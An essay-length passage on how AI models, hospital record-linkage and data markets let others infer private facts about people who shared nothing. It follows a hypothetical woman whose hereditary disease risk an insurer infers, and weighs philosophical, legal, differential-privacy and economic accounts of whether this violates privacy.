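*Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, published in 2024, tested whether seven models could infer attributes of a photograph's owner from clues such as objects and surroundings, rather than from pictures of people. The best result was 77.6% accuracy. Models that were more capable in general were also more accurate, so today's models may do better. Human annotators supplied the answers, so, as in the early Reddit experiment, accuracy measures how often a model agreed with people who examined the evidence.

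The owner of an image has usually chosen to post it, but the neighbour's picture of the cherry tree also shows Nora's house and its ramp. A model asked about the picture's owner might conclude from the ramp that the neighbour uses a wheelchair. To reach a conclusion about Nora, it would have to work out the address, find out who lives there and infer who the ramp is for.

Each of these steps can go wrong. Suppose the model has an 80% chance of finding the right address and a 90% chance of finding an up-to-date list of residents. Suppose also that 60% of ramps serve someone who still lives in the house, and that Nora shares hers with one other adult who is equally likely to need it. The chance that every step is right and Nora is the one who needs the ramp is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 22%. That is far from proof, but if only 5% of adults need a ramp, a 22% chance is enough to make an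 insurer treat her differently.

More pictures can make the early steps easier. Chen and colleagues describe recent systems that gather clues from a whole personal photo album. The neighbour's other pictures might show a street sign or a local shop, which would complete the address when combined with the house number. The neighbour might think each picture is harmless, and Nora would have no way of knowing the pictures existed.

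People in the background of a photograph are exposed more directly. According to Chen and colleagues, programs could estimate the gender and age of pedestrians with high precision before language models existed. They can do this without knowing who the pedestrians are. To identify someone by name, a program also needs something that links the face to a name, such as a friend's tag on a group photo. Hussain and colleagues point out that a group photo can reveal where everyone in it was, as well as who they are. If Ruth's photo shows Nora beside her outside a genetics clinic, a viewer can learn more about Nora from her being there than from her face.

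Inferences about traits that nobody can see are much less reliable. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* describes tools that try to infer sexual orientation from a portrait, for example, as inherently prone to error. A bystander has little chance to correct the error, because the person who runs the tool may be the only one who knows it produced an answer.

### Family links in hospital records

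Hospitals usually ask patients for an emergency contact, and many patients name a relative. In 2018 Fernanda Polubriaginof and colleagues used these entries to reconstruct families. *Electronic Health Record Analysis Shows Which Diseases Run in Families*, from Columbia University Irving Medical Center, explains that the contacts are often patients at the same hospital, so a program can connect the two people's records. The researchers inferred 7.4 million family relationships from 5.5 million records at three medical centres in New York, without using a language model.

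A few entries in hospital records can reveal many relationships. If four children each name the same mother, the records contain four relationships. A program can then infer six pairs of siblings, although none of the children named a brother or sister. It may be wrong about how closely the siblings are related, because they can have different fathers.

*Medical records-based chronic kidney disease phenotype for clinical care* describes a later use of the same method at Columbia. The program identified about 3.2 million relationships and grouped the patients into 223,307 families. The largest family had 134 members, probably none of whom had meant to give the hospital such a large family tree.

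Polubriaginof and colleagues wanted to estimate heritability, which is the share of the variation in a trait that genetic differences between people account for. They did so for about 500 traits and conditions. The basic idea is to compare how similar relatives are with how much of their DNA they share. In a simple model,

correlation between relatives = *r* × *h*² + *c*

where *r* is the share of DNA that the relatives have in common, *h*² is the heritability and *c* is the effect of living in the same home. Full siblings share about half of their DNA, so *r* is 0.5. If a trait has a correlation of 0.35 between siblings and the home contributes 0.10, the heritability is 50%. Someone who ignored the home would get 70%. The kidney study allowed for this by treating people with the same mother as members of one household.

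The heritability estimates agreed across the three medical centres and with earlier research, which suggests that most of the inferred relationships were right. However, the estimates describe populations, so a heritability of 50% does not mean that a patient's child has a 50% chance of the disease. The researchers also received the records only after the names had been removed.

The hospital still has the names. When Nora's mother went in for treatment, she might have listed Nora as her emergency contact and written "daughter" next to the name. Her file would then contain a diagnosis and the name of someone with a one-in-two chance of having inherited the disease. A model with access to the file could connect the two even if Nora had never been a patient there. Contacts who are also patients have given the hospital information about their own health, but a relative told the hospital how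 their records were connected.

### Who is most exposed by medical models

Hospitals and researchers also use patients' records to train models that make diagnoses. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, published in *Nature* in June 2026, Knolle, Menten and colleagues examined how easily an outsider could discover whose records a model was trained on. In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has some or all of a patient's record and tries to find out whether it was in the training data. Models tend to be slightly more confident about records they were trained on, which can reveal that a record was included.

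Learning that a person's record was in a model's training data can reveal something sensitive about them. If a hospital trained a model only on the records of people with cancer, anyone who learns that a patient's record was used also learns that the patient has cancer. Learning this reveals very little if the records came from the general population.

Knolle and colleagues used seven sets of medical data, including X-rays, heart recordings and emergency-department records. For each set, they trained 200 models on different random selections of patients, so they could compare models that had trained on a particular record with models that had not. They scored each record by the probability that a model that had trained on it would be more confident about it than a model that had not. A score of 0.5 means that confidence gives no indication of whether a model trained on the record, and a score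 of 1 means that it always does.

Across all patients, the attacks did little better than guessing, but for a few patients they were almost always right. An average can hide this. If 1% of patients have a score of 0.99 and everyone else has 0.5, the average is about 0.505. Some emergency patients remained highly exposed even when the attacker had only basic details such as their age, sex, symptoms and vital signs.

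Larger models put more patients at risk. In a set of skin images, no patients had a score of 0.95 or more with the smallest model the researchers compared, but one in ten did with a much larger model. The larger model was also better at diagnosis, so a hospital might have good medical reasons to choose it.

Some groups were more exposed than others. In the emergency-department data, Knolle and colleagues looked at the 1% of records that were easiest to attack. The share from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, was 126% higher than in the data as a whole. The share from Black patients was 31% higher, and the share from patients with cancer was 18% higher. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) notes that group size partly explains such differences. A small group provides fewer examples, so each record may have more influence on the model.

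Training a model on patients' records can affect their later care as well as their privacy. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) found that including a patient's old records in the training data changed a model's predictions about their new ones, even when the patient's health had changed. The model may respond to features of the patient instead of signs of disease, and so could give a wrong diagnosis.

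Both studies concern people whose own records were in the training data. Nora's records were not, so an attack on the model would not find them. But if a model was trained on the records of patients with the family's disease, including her mother's, an attack that exposed her mother would also reveal something about Nora. An attacker who was 90% sure that the training data included her mother's record could estimate Nora's chance of having inherited the disease at 45% or slightly more.

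## Whether a correct inference violates anyone's privacy

Suppose an insurer asks a model about Nora Ellery. The model infers from her sister Ruth's posts and her employer's staff list that she has an even chance of having inherited her mother's disease. The conclusion is correct, nobody hacked or stole anything, and Nora supplied none of the data. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether anyone has violated her privacy, partly because they mean different things by "privacy".

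### An argument that it does

The argument for a violation has three premises:

1. Nora has a claim that other people not know about her risk.
2. A reliable inference gives them that knowledge.
3. The way they gained the knowledge doesn't cancel her claim.

If all three are true, the inference violates her claim.

The first premise seems too strong, because people can't choose what to believe once they have the evidence. A nurse who hears Ruth talk about their mother will realise at once that any sister is at risk, and it would be strange to say the nurse has wronged Nora. A narrower claim avoids this problem. Munch and Mainz, in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, treat the right to privacy as a claim against acts of accessing personal information, such as reading a diary. Nora would then have a claim against the insurer, which set out to discover her risk, but not against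 the nurse.

One objection to the second premise is that many inferences yield only a probability. If 90% of people who drive a certain car vote Republican, someone who infers that a particular driver does is probably right but doesn't know it. According to the law blog Balkinization (2024), the law professor Ignacio Cofone still counts probabilistic knowledge as a loss of privacy. This is plausible, since an insurer can raise Nora's premium without knowing whether she has the gene. Her one-in-two chance of having it is also a fact that the insurer can know.

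The third premise is the most doubtful. If one person learns of Nora's risk by opening her letters and another infers it from public pages, only the first has obviously done something wrong. A defender of the premise can reply that Nora has the same reasons to want to hide her risk in both cases. But a shopkeeper has the same reasons to fear losing customers whether the cause is arson or a better shop, and has a claim only against the arsonist. The defender still has to explain what is wrong with reasoning from public facts.

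When people post about themselves, another objection is that they gave permission. Munch and Mainz imagine someone who sends a friend a beach photograph. The friend works out that the sender has early skin cancer and, because a wedding ring is missing, has probably quarrelled with their partner. On a broad view of permission, the sender allowed these inferences by sharing the picture. Munch and Mainz prefer a narrow view, on which the sender allowed the friend only to see it, because people often can't foresee what others will infer. Nora shared nothing, so the objection doesn't apply to her on either view. The argument for a violation is therefore stronger for her than for the people whose own writing was used in most of the experiments on language models.

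### The twins Peter and Carl

Munch and Mainz begin with a case in which two people's rights seem to conflict. Peter takes a genetic test, learns that he is predisposed to a heart disease and posts the news on social media. His identical twin Carl phones him, furious. Carl had taken a similar test years earlier and told nobody, because he thought the information wasn't his alone to share. Peter says his right to privacy lets him share facts about himself, while Carl says his own right to privacy lets him decide who learns facts about him.

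Munch and Mainz leave the twins' case undecided, but argue that a verdict for Carl mostly wouldn't apply to other cases, because a duty is fair only if people can usually find out what it requires. In their example, Miles tells a friend that he is worried about his brother, who has been behaving oddly, and takes care to reveal nothing about the brother's health. The friend has read a lot of medical papers and works out what is wrong. If Miles had a duty to prevent such inferences, he broke it without any way of knowing. Someone trying hard to obey the duty would also stay silent needlessly, for example in front of a person who had no idea that Peter has a brother.

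Genetics is an exception, in their view, because it is common knowledge that relatives share DNA. Peter could easily foresee what his post would reveal about Carl. Ruth could also foresee what her posts would reveal about her sister Nora, since she knew the disease was hereditary. But Ruth's posts were about their mother as well as herself. If their mother had not agreed to them, Ruth disclosed another person's diagnosis, which is a familiar privacy violation regardless of what anyone inferred from it. If their mother had agreed, Ruth's case is much like Peter's.

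Munch and Mainz (2023) raise a second objection to blaming the sharer in *The privacy dependency thesis and self-defense*. People may normally harm someone to stop a violation of their rights, if the harm is necessary and proportionate. If Peter's post would violate Carl's rights, Carl might be entitled to break Peter's phone to stop him. Munch and Mainz find it counterintuitive that even mild self-defence would be permissible in some cases of this kind. The objection is strongest where the connection is remote. In another of their examples, a customer who defaults on a loan helps a bank improve its model, and the bank then uses the model to turn down a similar customer. Few people would think the second customer may harm the first. Breaking a phone seems less absurd in the twins' case, and anyone who already sides with Carl may accept it.

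Both objections defend the person who shares data. Munch and Mainz leave open whether the person who draws the inference violates a right. They suggest that companies that routinely exploit such connections may have duties that sharers don't. The insurer can't use Miles's excuse, because it knows what it is trying to find out.

### Losing privacy without a violation

Nora could lose privacy without anyone having violated it. If she fainted at work and a medical bracelet slipped out of her sleeve, her colleagues would learn something private, but none of them would have done anything wrong. Skopek, in *Untangling Privacy* (2020), argues that much of the confusion about data and privacy comes from failing to distinguish losses from violations. A loss depends on what someone has learned about a person, while a violation depends on how they learned it.

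Skopek uses the distinction to challenge the common view that inferring personal information violates privacy rights. One of his examples is an employer who infers a health trait from other details in a job application and rejects the applicant. He thinks people are often wrong to call such cases privacy violations, though the employer may still have discriminated unlawfully.

On this view, Nora loses some privacy through the insurer's inference, but whether it also violates her rights depends on how the insurer obtained each piece of information. If the mother's diagnosis came from a stolen hospital file, obtaining it involved a wrong, although the mother was the most direct victim. If it came from a public post, there may have been no wrong. Skopek's view therefore conflicts with the third premise.

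Cofone also separates losses from wrongs, but his test doesn't depend only on how the information was obtained. He defines a privacy harm as "the wrong of producing unjustified privacy losses for others for private gain". An insurer that works out Nora's risk to charge her more could cause such a harm even if it used only public pages. The hard part is deciding whether the loss is unjustified, since the insurer will say that pricing risk is its business. Cofone's definition also treats a harm as a kind of wrong, whereas Calo (2011), in *Boundaries of Privacy Harm*, holds that a harm and a violation can each occur without the other. In Calo's terms, the insurer could harm Nora without violating her privacy.

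### Whether the information stays within its setting

The theory of contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2010, offers a reason why drawing inferences from public facts might be morally wrong. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is acceptable depends on the norms of the setting it came from, including norms about the kind of information, who receives it and on what terms. A friend may hear a secret because friends confide in each other, but publishing it would break the same norms.

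Members of a support forum describe illnesses to get help from other patients and their families. An insurer that collects their posts to set premiums breaks the norm that the posts are shared for that purpose, even if the forum is open to anyone. Under the theory, then, public information isn't always free to use, which gives the third premise some of the support it lacked.

The theory is less clear about the inference itself. Ruth's posts flowed from the forum to the insurer, but the insurer's model produced the estimate of Nora's risk without receiving it from anyone. Condemning that step would require a norm about who may draw which conclusions, and few such norms exist for language models.

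*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* gives some early evidence of what people might want those norms to be. The researchers built a tool that drew inferences from people's own ChatGPT histories, and 18 regular users rated 215 of them. Average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. They were much less comfortable when they imagined other companies using the results:

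| Who would use the inference | Average comfort, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| The AI platform, to improve conversations | 3.75 |
| Advertisers, to choose adverts | 2.58 |
| Outside tools that act for the user | 2.34 |

Participants were also less comfortable with intrusive inferences when they found them surprising (average comfort 1.74) than when they expected them (3.17). They were less willing to let the platform use inferences about their relationships than about their interests.

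All 18 participants had typed the conversations themselves or at least let them into their accounts, so none was a non-sharer. They said they trusted the platform more because they had chosen it and got something useful in return. Nora has made no such choice, so the scores for advertisers and outside tools are probably a better guide to how she would feel than the score for the platform. Even those scores come from a small group of mostly young Americans who knew AI well. The tool also sometimes treated text that another person had typed into a shared account as evidence about the participant, a kind of mistake that could affect non-sharers.

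However, a person's comfort with an inference doesn't settle whether it violated their privacy. They may be comfortable with it because they don't realise what an insurer could do with it.

### When the guess is wrong

Suppose the model confuses Nora with a namesake and wrongly tells the insurer that she has epilepsy. Under the three-premise argument, this does not violate her privacy, because nobody can know something false. Under the distinction between losses and violations, Nora has not lost any privacy either, if losing privacy means that someone learns a truth. Under contextual integrity, the insurer has still broken the forum's norms if it used the posts, whatever it concluded.

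The law professor Daniel Solove considers false information a privacy problem in its own right and calls it distortion. In *Against Privacy Essentialism* (2026), he discusses *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, a US Supreme Court case about a credit agency that had wrongly labelled people as terrorists. The court held that people couldn't sue if their reports hadn't gone to anyone else. Solove thinks the court overlooked other harms, such as distress and the risk of losing a loan or job because of a false record.

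The 18 users were uncomfortable with 15 of the 166 inferences they judged accurate and with 22 of the much smaller number they judged inaccurate, which supports taking wrong guesses seriously. A more accurate model would make fewer mistakes about Nora but reveal more true things about her, so improving accuracy can't solve both problems.

### Why many computer scientists say no

The statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that published statistics are safe only if nobody can use them to learn more about any individual than they could without them. The computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proved that no useful statistics can meet this standard. In Dwork's example, someone knows only that Terry Gross, an American radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. If a database reveals that the average is 66 inches, that person learns that Gross is 64 inches tall. *Differential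 Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) points out that Gross need not be in the database for this to happen.

Dwork and her colleagues therefore proposed a different standard, differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect what a procedure publishes. Let *D*₁ and *D*₂ be two data sets that differ by one person's record, and let *K* be a procedure that includes some randomness. *K* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs *S*,

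Pr[*K*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*K*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*]

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including someone's record can make any result at most 10.5% more likely. Adding random noise to each published count is one way to meet the standard. With ε at 0.1, the noise typically changes a count by about 10. Dwork acknowledged that people may still suffer a bad disclosure, but a contributor can be sure that "it will not be the presence of her data that causes it".

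The usual example is the discovery that smoking causes cancer. In *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024), a smoker called Rick takes part in a medical study that establishes the link, and his insurer may raise his premium as a result. But the study would have reached the same conclusion without him, so his participation made almost no difference to what the insurer could infer. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) considers a smoker born decades after the study began, so the study had no record of that person to leak.

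Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, defended the US Census Bureau, which was adopting differential privacy for the 2020 census. Other researchers had used the protected data to predict the ethnicity of North Carolina voters from their names and addresses. Their predictions were about as accurate as those made from the older data, so they concluded that the protection was incomplete. Bun and colleagues replied that differential privacy is meant to preserve patterns in a population while hiding individual records. They argued that such a prediction is about the relationship between name, place and ethnicity, that it changes if the person moves house, and that calling it a violation would be "to define science to be a privacy attack".

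This is a convincing defence of publishing the pattern, but a less convincing one of using it on a particular person, which is a separate act. Medical research could continue if insurers were forbidden to apply the finding that smoking causes cancer to their customers, but not if everyone were forbidden to learn such things.

Some supporters of differential privacy make a narrower claim than the slogan suggests. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* says the higher premiums are clearly harmful but do not result from a disclosure. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that computer scientists often say "privacy" when they mean confidentiality, the protection of data that people hand over. In that sense nobody can breach Nora's privacy, because she handed over nothing. The three-premise argument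 is about what others may find out about her, which is still an open question.

Critics have made a similar point. *Inferential or Differential* (2012) shows that adding noise to counts does little to prevent confident guesses about members of a large group. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 people with some combination of age, job and town have a disease. Changing each count by 10 shifts the proportion by less than one percentage point. An observer can still be about 80% sure that anyone with those features has the disease, including someone who was never in the data.

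### When the population is one family

The defence based on smoking works because the finding doesn't depend on any single participant. It doesn't work for Nora because her risk is inferred from both the rule of inheritance, which researchers could have learned from many other families, and her mother's diagnosis, which is a fact about one patient. Without that diagnosis, the rule wouldn't reveal anything particular about Nora. Moving house wouldn't change the prediction about her, though it might change the predictions about the voters in North Carolina.

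*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics* holds that an unwanted inference is a privacy breach only if including the individual's own information caused it. By that test, a leak of the mother's record would breach the mother's privacy but not Nora's. This is a sensible rule for what a statistical agency owes its contributors, but it doesn't account for the complaints of people like Nora, who had no say in whether the data existed.

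Differential privacy could still protect Nora in practice by protecting her mother. Suppose a registry of patients with the disease publishes statistics with ε at 0.1, and an insurer already thinks there is a 10% chance that Nora's mother is on it. If no other relative could be on it, the statistics can raise that probability to at most 10.9%. The insurer's estimate for Nora is half as high, so it rises from 5% to at most 5.5%. Ruth's post, which has no added noise, raises it to 50%.

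The protection weakens when several relatives contribute. If the registry includes either four members of the family or none, the two possible data sets differ by four records, and the limit rises from e^ε to e^(4ε). With ε at 1, the statistics could raise a suspicion of 10% to at most 23% if only the mother might be on the registry, but to as much as 86% if all four might be. A guarantee that is adequate for each relative alone may therefore do little to protect what the family has in common.

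### Whether the harm belongs to privacy

People who agree that the insurer has treated Nora badly may still disagree about whether to call it a privacy problem. Solove's 2006 taxonomy of privacy lists 16 types of problem in four groups: collecting information, processing it, spreading it and invading people's lives. He thinks no single feature is common to them all, but that they resemble one another in overlapping ways, as members of a family do.

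Angel and Calo, in *Distinguishing Privacy Law* (2024), argue that this approach lets almost any harm involving information count as a privacy problem once enough of the right people call it one. They think this makes it harder to weigh privacy against other values. For example, an auditor checking whether an insurer's model discriminates against families with a hereditary disease may need sensitive data about those families. If the discrimination and the audit are both "privacy problems", the label doesn't help anyone choose between them.

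Angel and Calo propose that a privacy problem must involve an observation that exposes people to an unbalanced information relationship and leaves them vulnerable or powerless. The insurer's relationship with Nora is unbalanced, and she can hardly challenge a conclusion she doesn't know about. It is less clear that anyone has observed her. Solove replies that they never define observation, and that the word's ordinary sense would exclude inference and even the disclosure of secrets.

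The objection is strong, but Angel and Calo probably don't intend to exclude cases like Nora's. They say that hiring software can be a privacy problem because it draws information from "surprising or nonconsenting sources", and Ruth's posts would be a surprising source for an insurer. Solove also calls their approach essentialist. They say they are not looking for a single definition of privacy, but a test that every privacy problem must pass works much like one.

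Solove's main argument is practical. He says courts and legislators have often ignored harms because their idea of privacy was too narrow, and he can't think of a case where too broad an idea left people less protected. He expects that an inference the law doesn't treat as a privacy problem will usually go unaddressed. He also points out that even a precise definition of privacy couldn't settle how to weigh privacy against fairness.

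Angel and Calo's distinction can still help in choosing a remedy. If the wrong is that the insurer learned about Nora's risk, she has to find out what it learned and how. If the wrong is that it charged her more because of a disease in her family, a rule against such pricing could protect her no matter where the insurer got the information.

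## Whether consent can govern data that describes several people

Ruth Ellery accepted the support forum's terms before she wrote about her mother's illness. Her posts also reveal her sister Nora's risk, but Nora never agreed to the terms. The law professor Salomé Viljoen writes in *Data Governance for a Society of Equals*, "I cannot consent on behalf of another," yet people in effect do so all the time. One of her examples is agreeing to a genetic test.

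### Vertical and horizontal relations

Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, distinguishes two relations that arise when someone shares data. The vertical relation is between that person and the data collector. The horizontal relation is between that person and others who share some feature with them, because a company or agency can use the data to infer things about those others. Ruth has a vertical relation with the forum and a horizontal one with Nora.

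Viljoen imagines a company, TattooView AI, whose program recognises gang tattoos. Adam, who regrets having been in a gang, uploads pictures of his tattoos to a site for enthusiasts. He labels them as gang tattoos, hoping to help identify other members. TattooView AI buys the site and trains its program on the pictures. Police then use the program to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. Adam chose to share the pictures and approves of the result, so giving him stronger rights over his data would not help Ben.

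If Adam had kept his pictures to himself, someone else with the tattoo could have supplied similar ones. Ben therefore has an interest in whether anyone collects pictures of that tattoo for this purpose, regardless of whose they are. Viljoen calls this a population-level interest. The idea fits a guess about Nora based on other payroll officers better than it fits the case of her mother's disease, where Nora has good reason to care about Ruth's posts in particular.

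TattooView AI wants Adam's pictures so that it can draw conclusions about people like Ben. In Viljoen's view, it is therefore a mistake to treat the effect on Ben as a side effect, like pollution that a factory would get rid of if it could. Adam's data is worth almost nothing until it is combined with other people's, so the company has a strong incentive to collect as much data as it can.

The effects can also be very unequal. In another of Viljoen's examples, Alice installs a doorbell camera, knowing that the company works with the local police. Her neighbours Beatrice, who is white, and Cara, who is Black, have not agreed to the filming. Both may benefit from a safer street, but Cara is at greater risk of violence as a result of the footage. Viljoen argues that data collection is wrong when it creates or worsens such unjust relations, which it can do even if everyone who supplied data agreed.

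### The case against individual rights

Viljoen criticises two common proposals for reform. One would make personal data a kind of property, so that companies had to pay for it. Adam would then receive some money, but police could still detain Ben. Payment would also encourage people to share more, and those who most needed the money would face the most pressure to sell.

The other proposal treats data as an extension of the person and gives people rights that they cannot sell. Adam could object if police used his pictures against him, but he could not stop them from using the pictures against Ben, who would have no say over Adam's data. Viljoen acknowledges that European law also places duties on companies regardless of what an individual chooses.

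A right to refuse can also harm other people, as she illustrates with household water. An imaginary company, Watercorp, records every time someone fills a kettle or brushes their teeth. It could use the records to help households save water, but also to raise prices at busy times or sell information about people's habits to insurers and employers. Waterorg, the public water authority in a town prone to drought, collects the same records to plan how to share out water as it becomes scarce. The driest districts are also the poorest, and a bad plan would hurt them most.

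Suppose a resident called Cate objects to Waterorg, a water authority, collecting her data. Under a system of individual rights, she could refuse Waterorg on the same grounds that she could refuse Watercorp. Refusing would do little for her, because Waterorg could estimate her water use from similar households nearby. But if many people refused, Waterorg might misjudge how much water the poorest districts need.

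Viljoen would therefore replace individual control with democratic control over the purposes and conditions of collection. Waterorg could even make collection compulsory, as long as the people affected had a real say in the decision. On this view, Watercorp's collection is wrong because households have no such say, and paying them or letting them leave would not give them one.

Waterorg differs from Watercorp in its purpose as well as in who controls it, which weakens the example. A law that let both plan water supplies but barred them from selling information to insurers would prevent much of the harm without changing who was in charge. To test whether democratic control is enough, suppose the town's voters told Waterorg to search the records for overcrowded homes so it could evict immigrants. Viljoen could still object, because she uses "democracy" to mean that people deal with one another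 as equals, which requires more than a majority vote.

### When a few people disclose enough for everyone

Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) argue in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* that informed consent and anonymity have been the main privacy protections for decades, but that both have inherent limits. They use the term "tyranny of the minority" for cases where a few people's disclosures let an observer draw inferences about everyone similar to them. One of their examples is the American retailer Target, which searched purchase histories for signs of pregnancy. Once a shop knows which purchases tend to go with pregnancy, it can apply the pattern to customers who never told it they were pregnant.

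A minority can be enough because the accuracy of such a pattern depends on how many people disclose, and hardly at all on their share of the population. Suppose 1,000 of a country's million office workers reveal whether they have some illness. A company can then usually estimate the proportion who have it to within about three percentage points. It makes almost no difference if the other 999,000 refuse to answer, or if the names of the 1,000 who answered are removed.

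However, the thousand have to be typical. If people with the illness are more willing to talk about it, the company will overestimate how common it is. It may then apply a false pattern to the people who stayed silent, and their silence makes the error harder to discover.

Barocas and Nissenbaum object that the choices of a few people undo the choices of the many. Viljoen's objection would apply even if the many had disclosed willingly. If most people on a street install doorbell cameras and Cara bears most of the risk, a majority has imposed its choice on a minority.

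*Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2023) focuses on the person a prediction is about. A company compares what it knows about that person's behaviour with data from many other people, which may be anonymous. In a German lecture, *Prädiktive Privatheit*, Mühlhoff defines a violation of predictive privacy as predicting sensitive information about a person without their knowledge and against their will, in a way that affects their opportunities and wellbeing.

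This definition covers an insurer that secretly estimates Nora's risk and raises her premium, but not a nurse who realises that Nora is at risk and does nothing about it. A wrong prediction can also count. Taken literally, though, the definition would not cover the insurer if it told Nora in advance, even if she objected, because it requires both that she not know about the prediction and that it be against her will. Requiring only one of these conditions would fix this, but a prediction that Nora welcomed would then count if nobody had told her about it.

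Mühlhoff's theory protects individuals from particular predictions, so it would cover a secret prediction about a wealthy executive's health, even though that prediction might not worsen any social inequality. Viljoen's theory is about the relations that data creates between groups. It would cover a policing program that made a whole neighbourhood less equal, even if nobody could show which prediction had harmed whom. Their remedies are more similar, because Mühlhoff also wants to regulate companies' "prediction power" instead of relying on each person to defend themselves.

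### Why people sell their data too cheaply

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit to someone outside a transaction. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a company that buys people's data to estimate their traits. It measures the loss of privacy by how much the data reduces the company's average squared error. The data in the model contains random noise, but the arithmetic is simpler if each person discloses a trait exactly.

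Suppose a company wants to estimate a trait of two people, Sam and Priya. The trait follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the correlation between Sam's value and Priya's is 0.6. If neither discloses anything, the company's best guess for Priya is 0, and its average squared error is 1. If Sam discloses a value *s*, the best guess for Priya becomes 0.6*s*, and the average squared error falls to

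1 − 0.6² = 0.64

By this measure, Sam has revealed 36% of what there was to learn about Priya. The company still knows her trait only roughly, because its typical error has fallen from 1 to 0.8 (the square root of 0.64).

Suppose that fully knowing a person's trait is worth $1.00 to the company, and that Priya and Sam each value keeping theirs private at $1.40. If the company learns only part of a trait, both amounts shrink proportionately. Neither person should sell, because they would lose more than the company gained. But if Priya expects Sam to sell, she expects to lose 36% of her privacy, worth about 50 cents, whatever she does. Refusing would protect only the remaining 64%, worth just under 90 cents, so she will accept 90 cents for her data. Sam will do the same if he expects Priya to sell.

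The company pays $1.80 for data worth $2.00, making a profit of 20 cents. Sam and Priya each give up $1.40 worth of privacy for 90 cents, so each is 50 cents worse off. Altogether, the sale destroys 80 cents of value, even though Sam and Priya both agreed to it and chose sensibly given what the other was doing.

They could avoid this if each trusted the other to refuse, since neither would then accept 90 cents. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the company can bring about whichever of these outcomes it prefers. That assumption is strong when two people can talk to each other, but more reasonable when a platform already has data on millions of strangers.

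The price falls further as more people sell. The table assumes that the correlation between any two people is 0.6.

| Others who have already disclosed | Share of the trait left to learn | Least a person would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $1.40 |
| 1 | 64% | $0.90 |
| 2 | 55% | $0.77 |
| 10 | 44% | $0.61 |
| No limit | 40% | $0.56 |

No matter how many people sell their data, 40% of the trait remains private, so the price never reaches zero. In Acemoglu and colleagues' two-person example, the price does come close to zero, because they set the correlation close to 1.

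*The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) finds that payments can approach zero for a different reason. In its model, an intermediary buys data from similar consumers and sells a manufacturer only anonymous information about the whole market. One person's data hardly changes the average of a large market, so the intermediary needs to pay that person almost nothing. The paper concludes that giving people control over their own data is "insufficient" to make its use efficient.

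The intermediary in their model can also profit by adding the same random error to everyone's data. The shared error makes the data less accurate, but it also makes one person's data a better substitute for another's, and therefore cheaper to buy. The result supports Viljoen's point that companies have reasons to exploit the connections between people, and sometimes to strengthen them.

A low price for data is therefore weak evidence that people don't value their privacy. VoxEU's *Can we have too much data* points out that this inference fails when other people have already revealed much of the information. Someone who values their privacy at $1.40 may accept 61 cents if ten others have already sold their data. A non-sharer like Nora loses privacy in the same way but receives no payment.

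Other people's data can also help a person. Bergemann and colleagues mention drivers whose location data helps others avoid traffic. In one version of their model, which they illustrate with health data, a consumer can use other people's information to correct an error they all share and better judge whether to buy a treatment. A seller who has only the others' data learns nothing about that consumer's need for the treatment.

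According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the market works well if the data of people who value privacy highly is not correlated with anyone else's. It works worst when their data is correlated with that of people who value privacy little, as with Ruth and Nora, and competition between platforms may not help. But this analysis adds up gains and losses in money, so a dollar that Cara loses counts the same as a dollar that the doorbell company gains, whereas Viljoen's theory gives a reason to care who loses it.

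### Whether anything could replace Ruth's consent

If Ruth's agreement is not enough, lawmakers could require everyone a post describes to agree before she publishes it. For posts about an inherited disease, that might include her mother, Nora and several cousins. If each of ten relatives had an independent 90% chance of agreeing, all ten would agree only 35% of the time. Asking them would also reveal the disease to any cousin who had never heard of it. The rule could not cover inferences drawn from the data of thousands of payroll officers, because it would have to give each officer a say over all the others' data.

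Ruth would lose much of her freedom to tell her own story. Caring for her mother and fearing the disease are part of her life, and she went to the forum for help with them. Viljoen describes a similar conflict over pregnancy. Amy wants to keep her early pregnancy secret, but a company uses data about similar women to infer a 95% chance that she is pregnant. A ban on collecting data about early pregnancy would help protect Amy, but other women want to record their own pregnancies in an app.

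Joint consent would also damage medical and social research. If a study needed four relatives of each volunteer to agree, and each relative had a 90% chance of agreeing, it would lose about a third of its volunteers. Families that are estranged or hide their illnesses would be the most likely to drop out, so the results might not apply to them. Asking a parent before imputing that parent's genotype is a much narrower requirement, because it leaves the child free to take part in other research.

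A veto would let Ruth post unless a relative objected, which would be easier for her. But Nora has no online accounts and might not find the posts until others had copied them. A violent father could also use a veto to stop his daughter from writing about her childhood, because she would be describing him too.

Nora could instead have a veto over how companies use Ruth's posts. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest letting people decide whether companies may use others' data to tailor the adverts and services they receive. If the same rule applied to insurance, Nora could forbid the insurer to use Ruth's posts in setting her premium, and Ruth could keep writing. Acemoglu and colleagues doubt whether people would trust companies to keep a promise to respect these choices. The insurer might also take an objection as a sign that the posts contain bad news. Forbidding the use unless Nora allowed it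 would reduce this problem, because most people would probably never change the setting, so leaving it unchanged would look less suspicious.

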